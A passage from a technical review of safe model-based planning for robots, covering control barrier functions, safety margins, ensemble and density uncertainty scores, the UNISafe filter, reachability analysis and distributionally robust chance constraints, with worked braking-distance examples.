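A simulated robot arm shows a similar gap between the model and the environment. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, used a learned barrier to correct each step of a plan in the model's internal space. A separate geometric simulator then checked the resulting arm movements for collisions. With one fixed obstacle and $\alpha = 0$, which forbids any fall in $h$, 88% of plans avoided collisions, but only 47% avoided collisions and reached the target.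 With $\alpha = 0.2$, these figures were 82% and 76%. With $\alpha = 1$, both were 58%.

Even at the strictest setting, about one plan in eight collided. This is partly because the correction is a linear approximation with a cap on its size, so a corrected plan can still break the rule even in the model. Still, the barrier did better than the collision classifier it replaced, which reached 64% success at its best setting.

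When the obstacle's position and size varied at random, the success rate fell to 33% at best. Ravula and Ramesh blame the larger number of inputs and a mismatch in the training data. The barrier had learned from the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, but the corrected planner reached different states, many of them already unsafe. The rule can keep a system safe if it starts out safe, but it isn't designed to bring one back from far beyond the limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a robot 10 cm beyond the limit has to recover only 5 mm in the next step.

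### How much margin helps

In the braking example, a larger margin made collisions less likely even on the unfamiliar floor, where the model is wrong. But too large a margin can leave the vehicle with no plan that satisfies the constraint. If it enters the room through a door 10 m from the wall, adding a 3 m margin to the predicted stopping distance of 8 m means it would have had to brake before reaching the door.

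Younger found that a margin can reduce violations, but that too large a margin can increase them. On the easier task, successive convexification violated the limit in 57% of episodes with no margin and in 7% with a margin of 0.5 m. On the harder task, the rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. The sampling planners' violation rates changed with the margin in much the same way.

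The geometry of the tasks helps explain the rise. With a margin of 0.5 m, each 0.2 m-radius hazard rules out a disc 0.7 m in radius, and each vase rules out a slightly larger one. On the harder task, the total area of these discs is more than twice that of the region where the objects stand. The discs overlap, so some gaps remain, but the robot often can't find a way through. As the margin grew from zero to 0.5 m, the share of steps at which the planner converged without finding a feasible plan nearby rose from 0% to 26% on the harder task and from 1% to 12% on the easier one.

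The planner still has to act when it can't satisfy the barrier. Successive convexification then treats the barrier as a heavy penalty, and the sampling planners choose among the sequences that break it least. Either way, the robot follows a plan that breaks the limit in the model.

Larger margins also reduced reward. On the easier task, the average return was highest, at 1.9 points, with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On the harder task, it was negative at 0.5 m, so on average the robot lost more reward by moving away from its goals than it gained.

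The 7% figure is two episodes out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of 20%. The steady improvement on the easier task may also be unusual, since on five of the six models the violation rate was lowest at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m. Younger found the best margins by counting violations in the environment. A designer with only recorded data can't do that before the planner's first run, so they have to set the margin by another method, such as conformal prediction.

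### Violations that followed a warning

At margins of 0.1 m or more, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the barrier check in the model. With successive convexification, about 1 in 2,500 plans that passed the check were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with about 1 in 30 plans that failed it.

In these tests, few collisions came from plans that looked safe in the model. The robot measured its distance to the hazards at every step, so each new plan started from an accurate position, and a robot heading for a hazard had to cross the margin before reaching it. By then the model could usually predict trouble, but the planner lacked a safe action to take in response. Younger lists the lack of a fallback as a limitation and suggests triggering one when the check fails.

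Even a simple fallback, such as stopping, might prevent many of these violations. A robot in Safety-Gymnasium starts clear of all obstacles, and on both of Younger's tasks the obstacles don't pursue it, so a robot that never moved would never break the limit. But if the robot stopped after every failed check, most stops would probably be unnecessary, because about 29 in 30 of these warnings had no violation within ten steps. Some warnings may also come too late for a moving robot to stop. Younger doesn't report how much time passed between the first warning and the violation.

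The check may also be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Younger's test layouts came from the same two tasks as the recordings, so the model had been trained on many similar situations. On the unfamiliar floor, the braking model would give no warning before a stop from 10 m.

### Agents that keep learning

Other researchers report near-zero safety costs on the same benchmark with agents that keep gathering data. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) described an early agent of this kind that could learn from camera images. One version plans with a constrained form of CEM, which also estimates the safety cost of each sampled sequence. If enough sequences are below the cost limit, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all sequences by cost, lowest first.

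Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 points of cost per episode in the image tasks, even though they wanted none. The cost model predicts a small positive cost even in completely safe states, so a limit of zero could have ruled out every plan. Scaled from a 1,000-step episode to a 15-step plan, this limit allows a predicted cost of only 0.03. They report "nearly zero-cost performance", measured as the average cost over ten such episodes. This result depended on what the model had learned to represent. The cost did not fall when they removed the part of training that teaches the model to reconstruct its observations.

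Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) argue in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a fixed limit is hard to choose. Early in training, the agent behaves unsafely and its estimates of future violations are high, so a strict limit rejects nearly every plan and learning stalls. A loose limit sharply increases violations. Even a limit of one unsafe step per three-step plan would allow about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode.

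Their agent, SPOWL, therefore sets the limit by comparison with a cautious policy, a network it trains to propose actions directly. It predicts the reward and cost of following the policy, and the planner looks for action sequences whose predicted reward is at least the policy's average and whose predicted cost is no higher than the policy's average. The agent takes the first planned action instead of the policy's proposal only if the planned action's estimated long-term reward is no lower and its estimated long-term cost no higher. More than 60% of the agent's actions came from plans.

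These estimates can also be too optimistic. SPOWL trains several networks to estimate future cost. When the researchers used the lowest estimate as the training target, dangerous violations followed, so they used the average instead.

Latyshev and colleagues measured these average results per episode after 5 million steps of interaction. TD-MPC2 is a similar planner that ignores safety costs.

| Agent | Return, PointGoal1 | Cost, PointGoal1 | Return, PointGoal2 | Cost, PointGoal2 |
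|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| SafeDreamer, rerun | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 179.0 |

SPOWL removed 97% of the cost on the easier task with almost no loss of return, but it lost half the return on the harder one. Zero cost is less impressive without a high return, since an agent can achieve it by barely moving. In the same study, SafeDreamer also had zero cost with a four-legged robot, but its return was 1.1, compared with 19.0 for SPOWL.

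### Why the results differ

The 21% in Younger's test and the "near-zero" cost of SPOWL measure different things. Younger ends each episode at its first violation and counts the episodes that had one. Latyshev and colleagues let the robot continue and add up the cost. If each unsafe step adds one to the cost, SPOWL's average of 1.5 could mean that every episode has one or two unsafe steps, or that one episode in 20 has 30. On the easier task, Younger's planner had a violation in 20% of episodes at margins of 0.1 m or more. Because each of those episodes stopped at its first unsafe step, the average was only 0.2 unsafe steps per episode, which looks lower than SPOWL's 1.5.

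The definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because SPOWL's robot also accomplished far more in each episode. Its return on the easier task was 26.9, against 1.3 for Younger's planner. Early endings can't explain the difference in return, since four in five of Younger's episodes on that task had no violation. SPOWL had about 0.06 unsafe steps per point of return, and Younger's planner had about 0.15. Younger's figure leaves out any unsafe steps that might have followed the first in an episode.

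Further interaction probably explains much of the rest. When an online agent executes a plan the model wrongly predicted to be safe, the real outcome enters its training data, and further training can correct the error. Younger's planner could make the same mistake in every episode. SPOWL also had a policy to use when its plans looked poor and, on the easier task, nearly six times as much data. None of these studies ran the same planner with and without further interaction, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

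SPOWL caused violations during training as it learned. Its average cost on the easier task was 0.0133 per training step, or about 66,500 points over 5 million steps. On the harder task, the total was about 140,000. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that early training may be unsafe and that this is a problem for real-world use. Younger's planner caused no violations while its model was learning, although the recordings also contained some.

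## Can a planner tell when its model is unreliable?

On the unfamiliar floor, the braking model predicts a safe stop, so the planner gets no warning of a collision. To catch this kind of error, a planner needs a score that rises when the model extrapolates and a rule for what to do when the score is high.

### Distance from the data

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its records. The designer chooses a function $k(x,x')$ for the covariance between the average outcomes at two inputs, usually high for similar inputs and near zero for very different ones. Given the records, the variance of the average outcome at a new input $x$ is

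$$\sigma^2(x) \;=\; k(x,x) \;-\; k_x^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_x.$$

The vector $k_x$ holds the covariances between the new input and each recorded one, $K$ holds those among the recorded inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the random scatter. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. Far from every recorded input, $k_x$ is close to zero, so the data barely reduce the uncertainty.

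Suppose the braking vehicle can measure how slippery a floor is, and has recorded 100 stops on floors with the same reading. Before seeing any data, the designer estimates the average stopping distance as 8 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m. A common choice for the covariance between the average stopping distances at two readings is $k = 2^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the difference between the readings. With this choice, the records reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 5 cm on the familiar floors. If the unfamiliar floor is at $d = \ell$, the standard deviation there is still 1.6 m, and the margin for a 1% risk grows from 1.16 m to 3.88 m. The vehicle then brakes 11.88 m from the wall, and its real risk is about 0.2%.

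This protection depends on the length scale $\ell$, which controls how far the model generalises from each record. If the designer sets it ten times too long, the vehicle brakes at 9.26 m and hits the wall in 40% of stops. The designer can't determine the right setting from records of only one kind of floor. The sensor also has to detect what makes a new floor different, or the model can't distinguish it from the old ones.

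Exact Gaussian processes become slow on large datasets because computing time grows with the cube of the number of records. For large neural world models, researchers more often use disagreement between models.

### Disagreement and density

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually with different random starting weights and data order. The members tend to agree where they have data and may disagree elsewhere, as in Ni and colleagues' choice between two options.

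Suppose five members of an ensemble predict average stopping distances of 7.2, 7.9, 8.4, 9.1 and 9.9 m on the unfamiliar floor. Their mean is 8.5 m and their standard deviation is 0.94 m. If the planner combines this spread with the 0.5 m of scatter that each member predicts, the vehicle brakes at 10.97 m for a nominal 1% risk, but the real risk is about 2%. If all five members instead predict 8 m, the vehicle brakes at 9.16 m, as it would with a single model.

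*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that disagreement does not explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. A density score makes that comparison by estimating how common the input is in the training data. A related method measures how far the network's internal features for an input are from its features for the training data.

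Scoring only the predicted state can fail badly, because a world model may respond to an unfamiliar action by predicting a familiar state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a hazard that its training data never covered. The model predicts that the car jumps to a safe position, which looks ordinary on its own. Only the combination of the earlier state and the action is unusual. In one test, a filter using a density score for states alone recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when the score also included the action.

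### Penalty or constraint?

A planner can subtract an uncertainty score from the reward or refuse plans whose score is too high. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020), a method for learning a policy from recorded data, takes the first approach. It replaces the predicted reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is an ensemble's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors, a policy's expected return in the penalised model can't exceed its real expected return. This bound on expected return doesn't limit the probability of violating a safety constraint.

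MOReL, published the same year by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, labels a state-action pair unknown if the predictions of two ensemble members differ by more than a threshold. It then ends the imagined run in a halt state with a low reward. This is closer to a constraint, but the penalty for halting is still finite, so a large enough reward earned beforehand can offset it.

Suppose a familiar route earns 20 points with no uncertainty, and a shortcut across the unfamiliar floor has a predicted reward of 30 and an uncertainty of 12. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortcut scores 24, so the planner chooses it. With $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut scores 18 and the planner chooses the familiar route, but a predicted reward of 35 would make it choose the shortcut again. The shortcut's predicted reward comes from the model in the region where it is least reliable. A constraint such as $u \le 5$ excludes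 the shortcut whatever its predicted reward.

The constraint prevents reward from outweighing the score only while the planner enforces it. When Younger's convex planner found no feasible plan, it turned its barrier into a heavy penalty, which reward can outweigh. No way of using the score helps if the score is low where the model is wrong.

### Which states are already too late?

A planner that refuses only unsafe states may act too late. If the vehicle needs 8 m to stop and is 7 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. Reachability analysis finds such states by giving each one a safety value, the smallest safety margin that the system will have from then on if it acts as safely as possible:

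$$V(z) \;=\; \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the margin in the current state, which is negative in a failure, and $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin reached, so later safety can't make up for an earlier collision. If the vehicle needs 8 m to stop, the value is 2 m when it is 10 m from the wall and −1 m when it is 7 m away.

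For a small system with known dynamics, a computer can solve this equation on a grid. For a learned internal state with hundreds of dimensions, researchers use reinforcement learning to train networks that approximate the safety value and the safest action, often on trajectories generated by the world model. Any error in the world model then affects the learned safety value.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) accounts for model uncertainty by treating the worst future violation as a random quantity, because different predictions from an uncertain model lead to different outcomes. It requires a chosen quantile of this violation to be at or below zero. With the 99% quantile, this is a chance constraint on the whole future, with a risk level of 1%. The method still relies on the learned model's spread of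 predictions to include what really happens.

### How UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues also count unfamiliarity itself as a failure. Their method, UNISafe, starts with a Dreamer-type world model that works from camera images and other readings. A classifier trained on labelled recordings uses the model's internal state $z$ to estimate the margin $\ell(z)$ to known failures, such as a falling block.

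Next, they train a separate ensemble of five small networks (ten in the car experiments) to predict the next internal state. Each network outputs a normal distribution $f_k$, with its own estimate of the random scatter. The uncertainty score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

$$u \;=\; H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log\!\int f(x)^2\,dx.$$

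The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term measures the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second subtracts the average spread within each one. The difference reflects how much the networks disagree, and is zero when they all predict the same distribution.

In the braking example, suppose the averages predicted by two networks differ by 1 m. If each network predicts a scatter of 0.5 m, the score is 0.38. If each predicts a scatter of 2 m, the score is only 0.03 because the two distributions largely overlap. The score is therefore less sensitive to differences that are small compared with the predicted scatter. It also cannot exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ networks, or about 1.6 for five, so it can't distinguish between very large disagreements of different sizes.

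The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses scores on held-out data to set a bound with a stated probability of holding. In the main simulated robot task, Seo and colleagues held out 100 trajectories and, for each one, found the score that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They set the threshold at the 96th smallest of these 100 values. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, no more than 5% of its steps will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how often unfamiliar ones go undetected.

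UNISafe then replaces the ordinary margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) \;=\; \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Reachability analysis with this margin also rules out states from which the robot can no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition.

UNISafe is a safety filter for any controller, including a human operator. It predicts the result of each proposed action and allows the action if the uncertainty is below the threshold and the safety value is high enough. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action it has learned. One version halts the robot if even that action is too uncertain.

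### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The clearest test of unseen hazards used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures, so the whole failure region was unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues knew the true dynamics, so they could check the filter's classifications against the correct safety values. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Its performance depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states correctly classified to 43%.

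In another car test, the data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit an obstacle. A filter that considered only known failures judged 30% of unsafe states to be safe, while UNISafe made this mistake for 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, against 63% for the other filter. Over all safe starting positions, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, the two filters judged states equally well, probably because few hazards were still unfamiliar.

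The main simulated robot task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results over 1,000 starting conditions for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A run was incomplete if time ran out before the robot succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Failures | Incomplete | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
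| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe, density score | 24% | 10% | 66% |
| UNISafe, plain ensemble variance | 18% | 28% | 54% |

Plain variance gave the lowest failure rate but often prevented the robot from finishing. The divergence score's main benefit was leaving fewer runs unfinished while keeping failures almost as low. Even so, UNISafe changed 38% of the policy's actions, and one run in five failed.

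Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the model on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter that could intervene. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that guards only against known failures. UNISafe's rate is based on four collapses in 50 replays, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 19%. The replays show that UNISafe can interrupt bad actions, but they don't measure how often it would let a good player finish.

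In another simulated experiment, Seo and colleagues trained a policy on recorded data, using the same divergence score as an uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$. The policy failed in 63% of runs on the block task and in 95% on a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. The reduction can't be attributed solely to using a constraint, because they tried only one penalty strength and the filter also used labelled failures and searched for states that lead to failure.

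### When the models agree and are wrong

Members of an ensemble learn from the same data and usually have the same design, so they can make the same mistake. If every recorded stop was on a dry floor, five networks may all predict 8 m on a wet one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Adding networks doesn't help if they share the error. Disagreement between members also can't reveal a hazard that the encoder has left out of the internal state.

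Search can make this worse. Among thousands of plans, there will be some where the model is seriously wrong but the networks happen to agree, and these can pass an uncertainty limit. UNISafe checks one proposed action at a time, but it learns its replacement actions by searching for high safety values, so it may face the same problem.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement matches error in RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot that uses a MOPO-style penalty. On ten 20-second recordings of the robot, disagreement ranked the errors well over predictions of up to 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect ordering).

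The disagreement was far too small relative to the actual errors. One standard deviation should cover about 68% of normally distributed errors, but it covered 16% at the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 over 100 steps. A designer can correct for a constant factor by raising the penalty, but not for one that grows with the length of the prediction.

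Coverage is low partly because the five ensemble members share 89% of their parameters. The program also averages their predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them, so their differences can't accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Among models that Singh retrained and tested on held-out recordings, coverage was 42% with shared parameters and 48% with three independent networks.

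A safety margin in metres depends on the size of the spread, so a spread that is 6.6 times too small makes the margin 6.6 times too small. A calibrated threshold like UNISafe's mainly needs the right ranking, with dangerous transitions scoring higher than familiar ones. However, Singh's evidence for the ranking comes from one robot walking on flat ground, so it provides little support for relying on the ranking in unfamiliar conditions.

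In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested this more directly on Cheetah, a simulated running task, using five predictors that shared an image encoder. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement between the predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.03, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions were worst among these less familiar transitions. A disagreement threshold might still help if these transitions had higher disagreement as a group than familiar ones, but a correlation within the group doesn't test that.

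Vakalis also cites Berger and colleagues (2026), who found that disagreement can fall while physical error grows in trajectories imagined by the type of recurrent model that Dreamer uses. UNISafe uses the same type of model, though its separate ensemble may behave differently.

One possible response is to combine models of different kinds, which are less likely to share a mistake caused by their design. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between such an ensemble's uncertainty and its errors in predicting forces on atoms. On the paper's test set, predictions with low uncertainty almost never had large errors. It is unclear whether this carries over to robots, and models of every kind may still be wrong about a wet floor if none of them was trained on data from one.

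Adding a measure of distance from the data seems another natural remedy, but Vakalis found mixed results. An equal mix of disagreement and distance slightly improved the ranking for the five Cheetah predictors. Vakalis then applied the same mix, unchanged, to two other kinds of world model on the same task:

| Rank correlation with error | Disagreement | Distance | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
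| LeWorldModel | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Distance alone was much weaker, and adding it made the ranking slightly worse in both cases. A designer would therefore have to retest such a combination for each new model.

### How large is an unfamiliar error?

A threshold set on familiar data doesn't measure the errors beyond it. Suppose 95% of familiar stops have a score below 0.2. A stop with a score of 0.3 could be wrong by 10 cm or by 5 m, and the calibration data contain no similar stops to show which. A stop with a score of 0.1 could also be badly wrong if the networks all make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues accept that predictions for familiar transitions can be inaccurate, and they don't claim a guarantee for the whole filter.

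Rescaling the disagreement using measured errors can help, but only where there are measurements. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. With these multipliers, close to 68% of the released RWM-U model's errors fell within one standard deviation, as intended. But over 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, so large errors, which matter most for a safety limit, were about three times as common as the rescaled spread implied. Singh could not establish whether these recordings were in the model's training data. When models were retrained and tested on recordings excluded from their training data, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 tests.

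### The cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

Unfamiliar actions can be safe. If every recorded stop began between 8 and 12 m from the wall, braking gently from 30 m would be unfamiliar but clearly less dangerous. A filter that forbids all unfamiliar actions would forbid this one.

The same problem arose in the car tests with the central obstacle. The car could avoid the obstacle by driving out of the mapped area. The region outside was safe but absent from the data, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot would need some other way to know that the unfamiliar region was safe.

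Avoiding unfamiliar situations also left more runs unfinished in the block task. With a policy that imitated recorded examples, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 28%. Stopping to avoid failure may suit a robot arm that can wait for help, but not a vehicle in fast traffic.

A better uncertainty score can reduce these unnecessary interventions. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the real Jenga task, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot kept working. The robot halted after larger visual changes. The filter let the robot continue despite a new appearance as long as the networks' predictions still agreed.

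More varied data can also make safe but unfamiliar actions familiar, and some filters adjust their thresholds as real outcomes arrive. Recordings of failures are useful too. When Seo and colleagues trained the model and filter only on successful block-pulling runs, which left every failure unfamiliar, 28% of runs failed, compared with 20% when the data included failures.

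## Can a plan be made safe for every plausible model?

An uncertainty score can flag a prediction as unreliable, but the planner still needs to know how bad the outcome could be. A distributionally robust planner replaces the model's single predicted distribution with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be the true one. The risk level must hold for all of them:

$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; Q\big(g(x,\xi)\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon.$$

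$\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set and $Q$ is one of its members. The other symbols mean the same as in an ordinary chance constraint. The plan's real risk is at most $\varepsilon$ if the true distribution is in the set. Otherwise the constraint guarantees nothing, though the plan may still be safe.

The vehicle has to brake 11.33 m from the wall to keep the risk at 1% on the unfamiliar floor, but the ordinary margin had it brake at 9.16 m. How much an ambiguity set improves on the ordinary margin depends on what the designer includes in the set.

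### Every distribution with the same mean and variance

A simple ambiguity set contains all distributions with a given mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever their shape. Cantelli's inequality limits the upper tail of every one of them:

$$P(\xi\ge\mu+t)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives a braking distance of $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. For a 1% risk, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. With the familiar floors' mean of 8 m and standard deviation of 0.5 m, the vehicle brakes at 12.97 m. A smaller margin would not cover the whole set, because in one member, 99% of stops take 7.95 m and 1% take 12.97 m.

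Braking at 12.97 m works very well on the unfamiliar floor, where about 1 stop in 28,000 would end in a collision, but only by luck. The true distribution has a mean of 9 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, so it isn't in the set. The extra room was meant to cover oddly shaped distributions with a mean of 8 m, and it was also enough for a mean of 9 m. On a floor with a mean of 12 m and the same standard deviation, the vehicle would hit the wall in 16% of stops.

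### A ball around the learned distribution

Another approach is to include every distribution within some distance of the learned one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of that distance, although it isn't symmetric. For a candidate $Q$ and the learned distribution $P$ with densities $q$ and $p$, it is $\int q\ln(q/p)$, in units called nats. From the learned distribution to the real one on the unfamiliar floor, it is

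$$\ln\frac{0.5}{1}+\frac{1^2+(9-8)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}-\frac12\;=\;2.81 \text{ nats}.$$

A ball of this radius is just large enough to contain the new floor. To find its worst case, let $p$ now be the collision probability in the learned model at some braking distance. The cheapest way to raise it to $q$ is to scale up all the collisions by one factor and scale down everything else by another, which costs

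$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The planner needs a distance at which raising the risk to 1% would use up all 2.81 nats. Because only 1% of the probability has to move, $p$ must be about $10^{-124}$. In the normal model, the planner must therefore brake at 19.9 m, which is 23.8 standard deviations beyond the mean.

The direction of the divergence matters too. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the new floor is only 0.82 nats away, but a ball of that radius includes distributions in which 56% of stops are arbitrarily long, so no braking distance is safe for all of them.

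The 1-Wasserstein distance is easier to interpret. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other, and here it comes in metres. The learned and real distributions are 1.01 m apart, because nearly every stop on the new floor is longer, typically by about a metre. But a ball with that radius also contains distributions that use the whole allowance on a few stops. If only the longest 1% move, each can move $1.01/0.01 = 101$ m. Those stops average 9.33 m in the model, so the vehicle has to brake about 110 m from the wall. More generally, for distances well beyond the model's predictions,

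$$x\;\approx\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon+\frac{r}{\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the radius. A 2-Wasserstein distance averages squared shifts, which makes it expensive to move a few stops a long way. With that measure, the new floor is 1.12 m from the model, and the braking distance falls to 20.5 m.

### Choosing the set and its radius

All three sets require more than the 11.33 m that the vehicle needs, mostly because they contain distributions that no floor would produce. If the designer knows that stopping distances are normal and removes all other shapes, the distances fall sharply:

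| Ambiguity set | Any shape | Normal distributions only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar mean and variance | 13.0 m | 9.2 m |
| KL ball, 2.81 nats | 19.9 m | 11.7 m |
| 1-Wasserstein ball, 1.01 m | 110 m | 12.4 m |

The balls in the right-hand column still contain the real distribution, so their guarantee holds. The set with the familiar mean and variance now contains only the learned distribution, so it no longer gives the protection it had provided by accident.

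Physical limits can help in the same way. *Nonlinear Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimal Control* (Zhong and Zhu, 2023) assumes that the designer knows bounds on the random disturbances. If the vehicle could stop within 15 m on any floor, braking at 15 m would be safe for every distribution in any of these sets. Such a limit has to come from engineering knowledge, since records from familiar floors can't supply it.

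The radii above were calculated from the new floor's true distribution, which the designer doesn't have. A KL radius of 0.19 nats or a 1-Wasserstein radius of 2 cm would also give 11.33 m, even though the new floor is outside both balls. Used this way, the radius is just another safety margin, which a designer could adjust to get any braking distance. It supports a guarantee only if there is reason to believe that the ball contains the true distribution.

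Sampling error alone is a poor basis for choosing the radius. A statistician can set the radius to the likely distance between the recorded stops and the distribution that produced them, but this distance shrinks as more stops are recorded. With enough stops on familiar floors, the ball becomes tiny and the braking distance nearly returns to 9.16 m.

### A radius that grows away from the data

Micheli, Summers and Lygeros (2022), in *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics*, avoid this problem for linear systems by making the radius depend on the plan. Let $z^i$ be the starting state and control inputs of recording $i$, and $y^i$ the states that followed. For a new plan $z$, their controller takes each recorded outcome and corrects it for the difference between the two plans:

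$$\hat y^i(z)\;=\;y^i+\hat L\,(z-z^i),$$

where the matrix $\hat L$ is the learned model. If the true matrix is $L$, the error in this prediction is $(\hat L-L)(z-z^i)$. It is zero if the new plan repeats the recording and grows in proportion to the difference between them. The radius of their 1-Wasserstein ball is therefore

$$r(z)\;=\;\gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|z-z^i\|\;+\;r_N,$$

where $\gamma$ bounds the error in the matrix and $r_N$ allows for having only $N$ recordings. The planner then requires CVaR to meet the safety limit for every distribution in the ball. They prove that the resulting plan meets the real CVaR limit with a confidence that the designer chooses.

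The proof assumes a valid $\gamma$, random disturbances without heavy tails, and a system that is linear and doesn't change over time. A new floor that alters the dynamics would violate the last condition. The term $r_N$ also shrinks slowly as the number of recordings grows. For two state variables predicted over five steps, the formula requires about 1,000 times as many recordings to halve it.

Micheli and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables. The controller had to keep the first as close to 1 as possible without exceeding it, so the best performance was right at the limit. With ten recordings, a very small radius for the ambiguity set led to many violations, and a larger one reduced them but worsened performance. Because the theoretical radius is usually too conservative, they also estimated a radius from the data. They left out each recording in turn,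 predicted it from the others, and fitted the two parts of the radius to the prediction errors. Over 50 repetitions with 10 to 40 recordings, this controller had fewer violations than one with no ambiguity set, and its performance was only slightly worse. The advantage shrank as the number of recordings grew. The proof doesn't cover a radius estimated this way.

*Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Data-enabled Predictive Control* (Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler, 2021) predicts by combining recorded trajectories directly, without a learned matrix. It also assumes a linear system. Its chance constraint holds with high confidence for one planned trajectory, but the paper leaves a guarantee for repeated replanning to future work.

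Ambiguity about the disturbance can compound over several steps, as prediction error does, and it grows quickly if the system amplifies existing errors. A plan can limit this growth by including feedback that corrects part of each deviation. Zhong and Zhu build such feedback into plans for nonlinear systems. On a simulated mass-spring system, they found that feedback could contain the ambiguity but a fixed sequence of controls could not.

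The method assumes that the dynamics are known and only the disturbance is uncertain. It also limits the average predicted state rather than the probability of a violation, so it gives much weaker protection than a chance constraint.

### An error bound from nearby data

For a nonlinear learned model, a designer can bound the prediction error by limiting how quickly it changes. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use a Lipschitz constant for this. If $f$ is the true dynamics and $g$ the learned model, the constant $L$ is the most that the error $f-g$ can change per unit of distance between inputs. At a new input $x$, the error is then at most

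$$\|f(x)-g(x)\|\;\le\;L\,\|x-\bar x\|+\|f(\bar x)-g(\bar x)\|,$$

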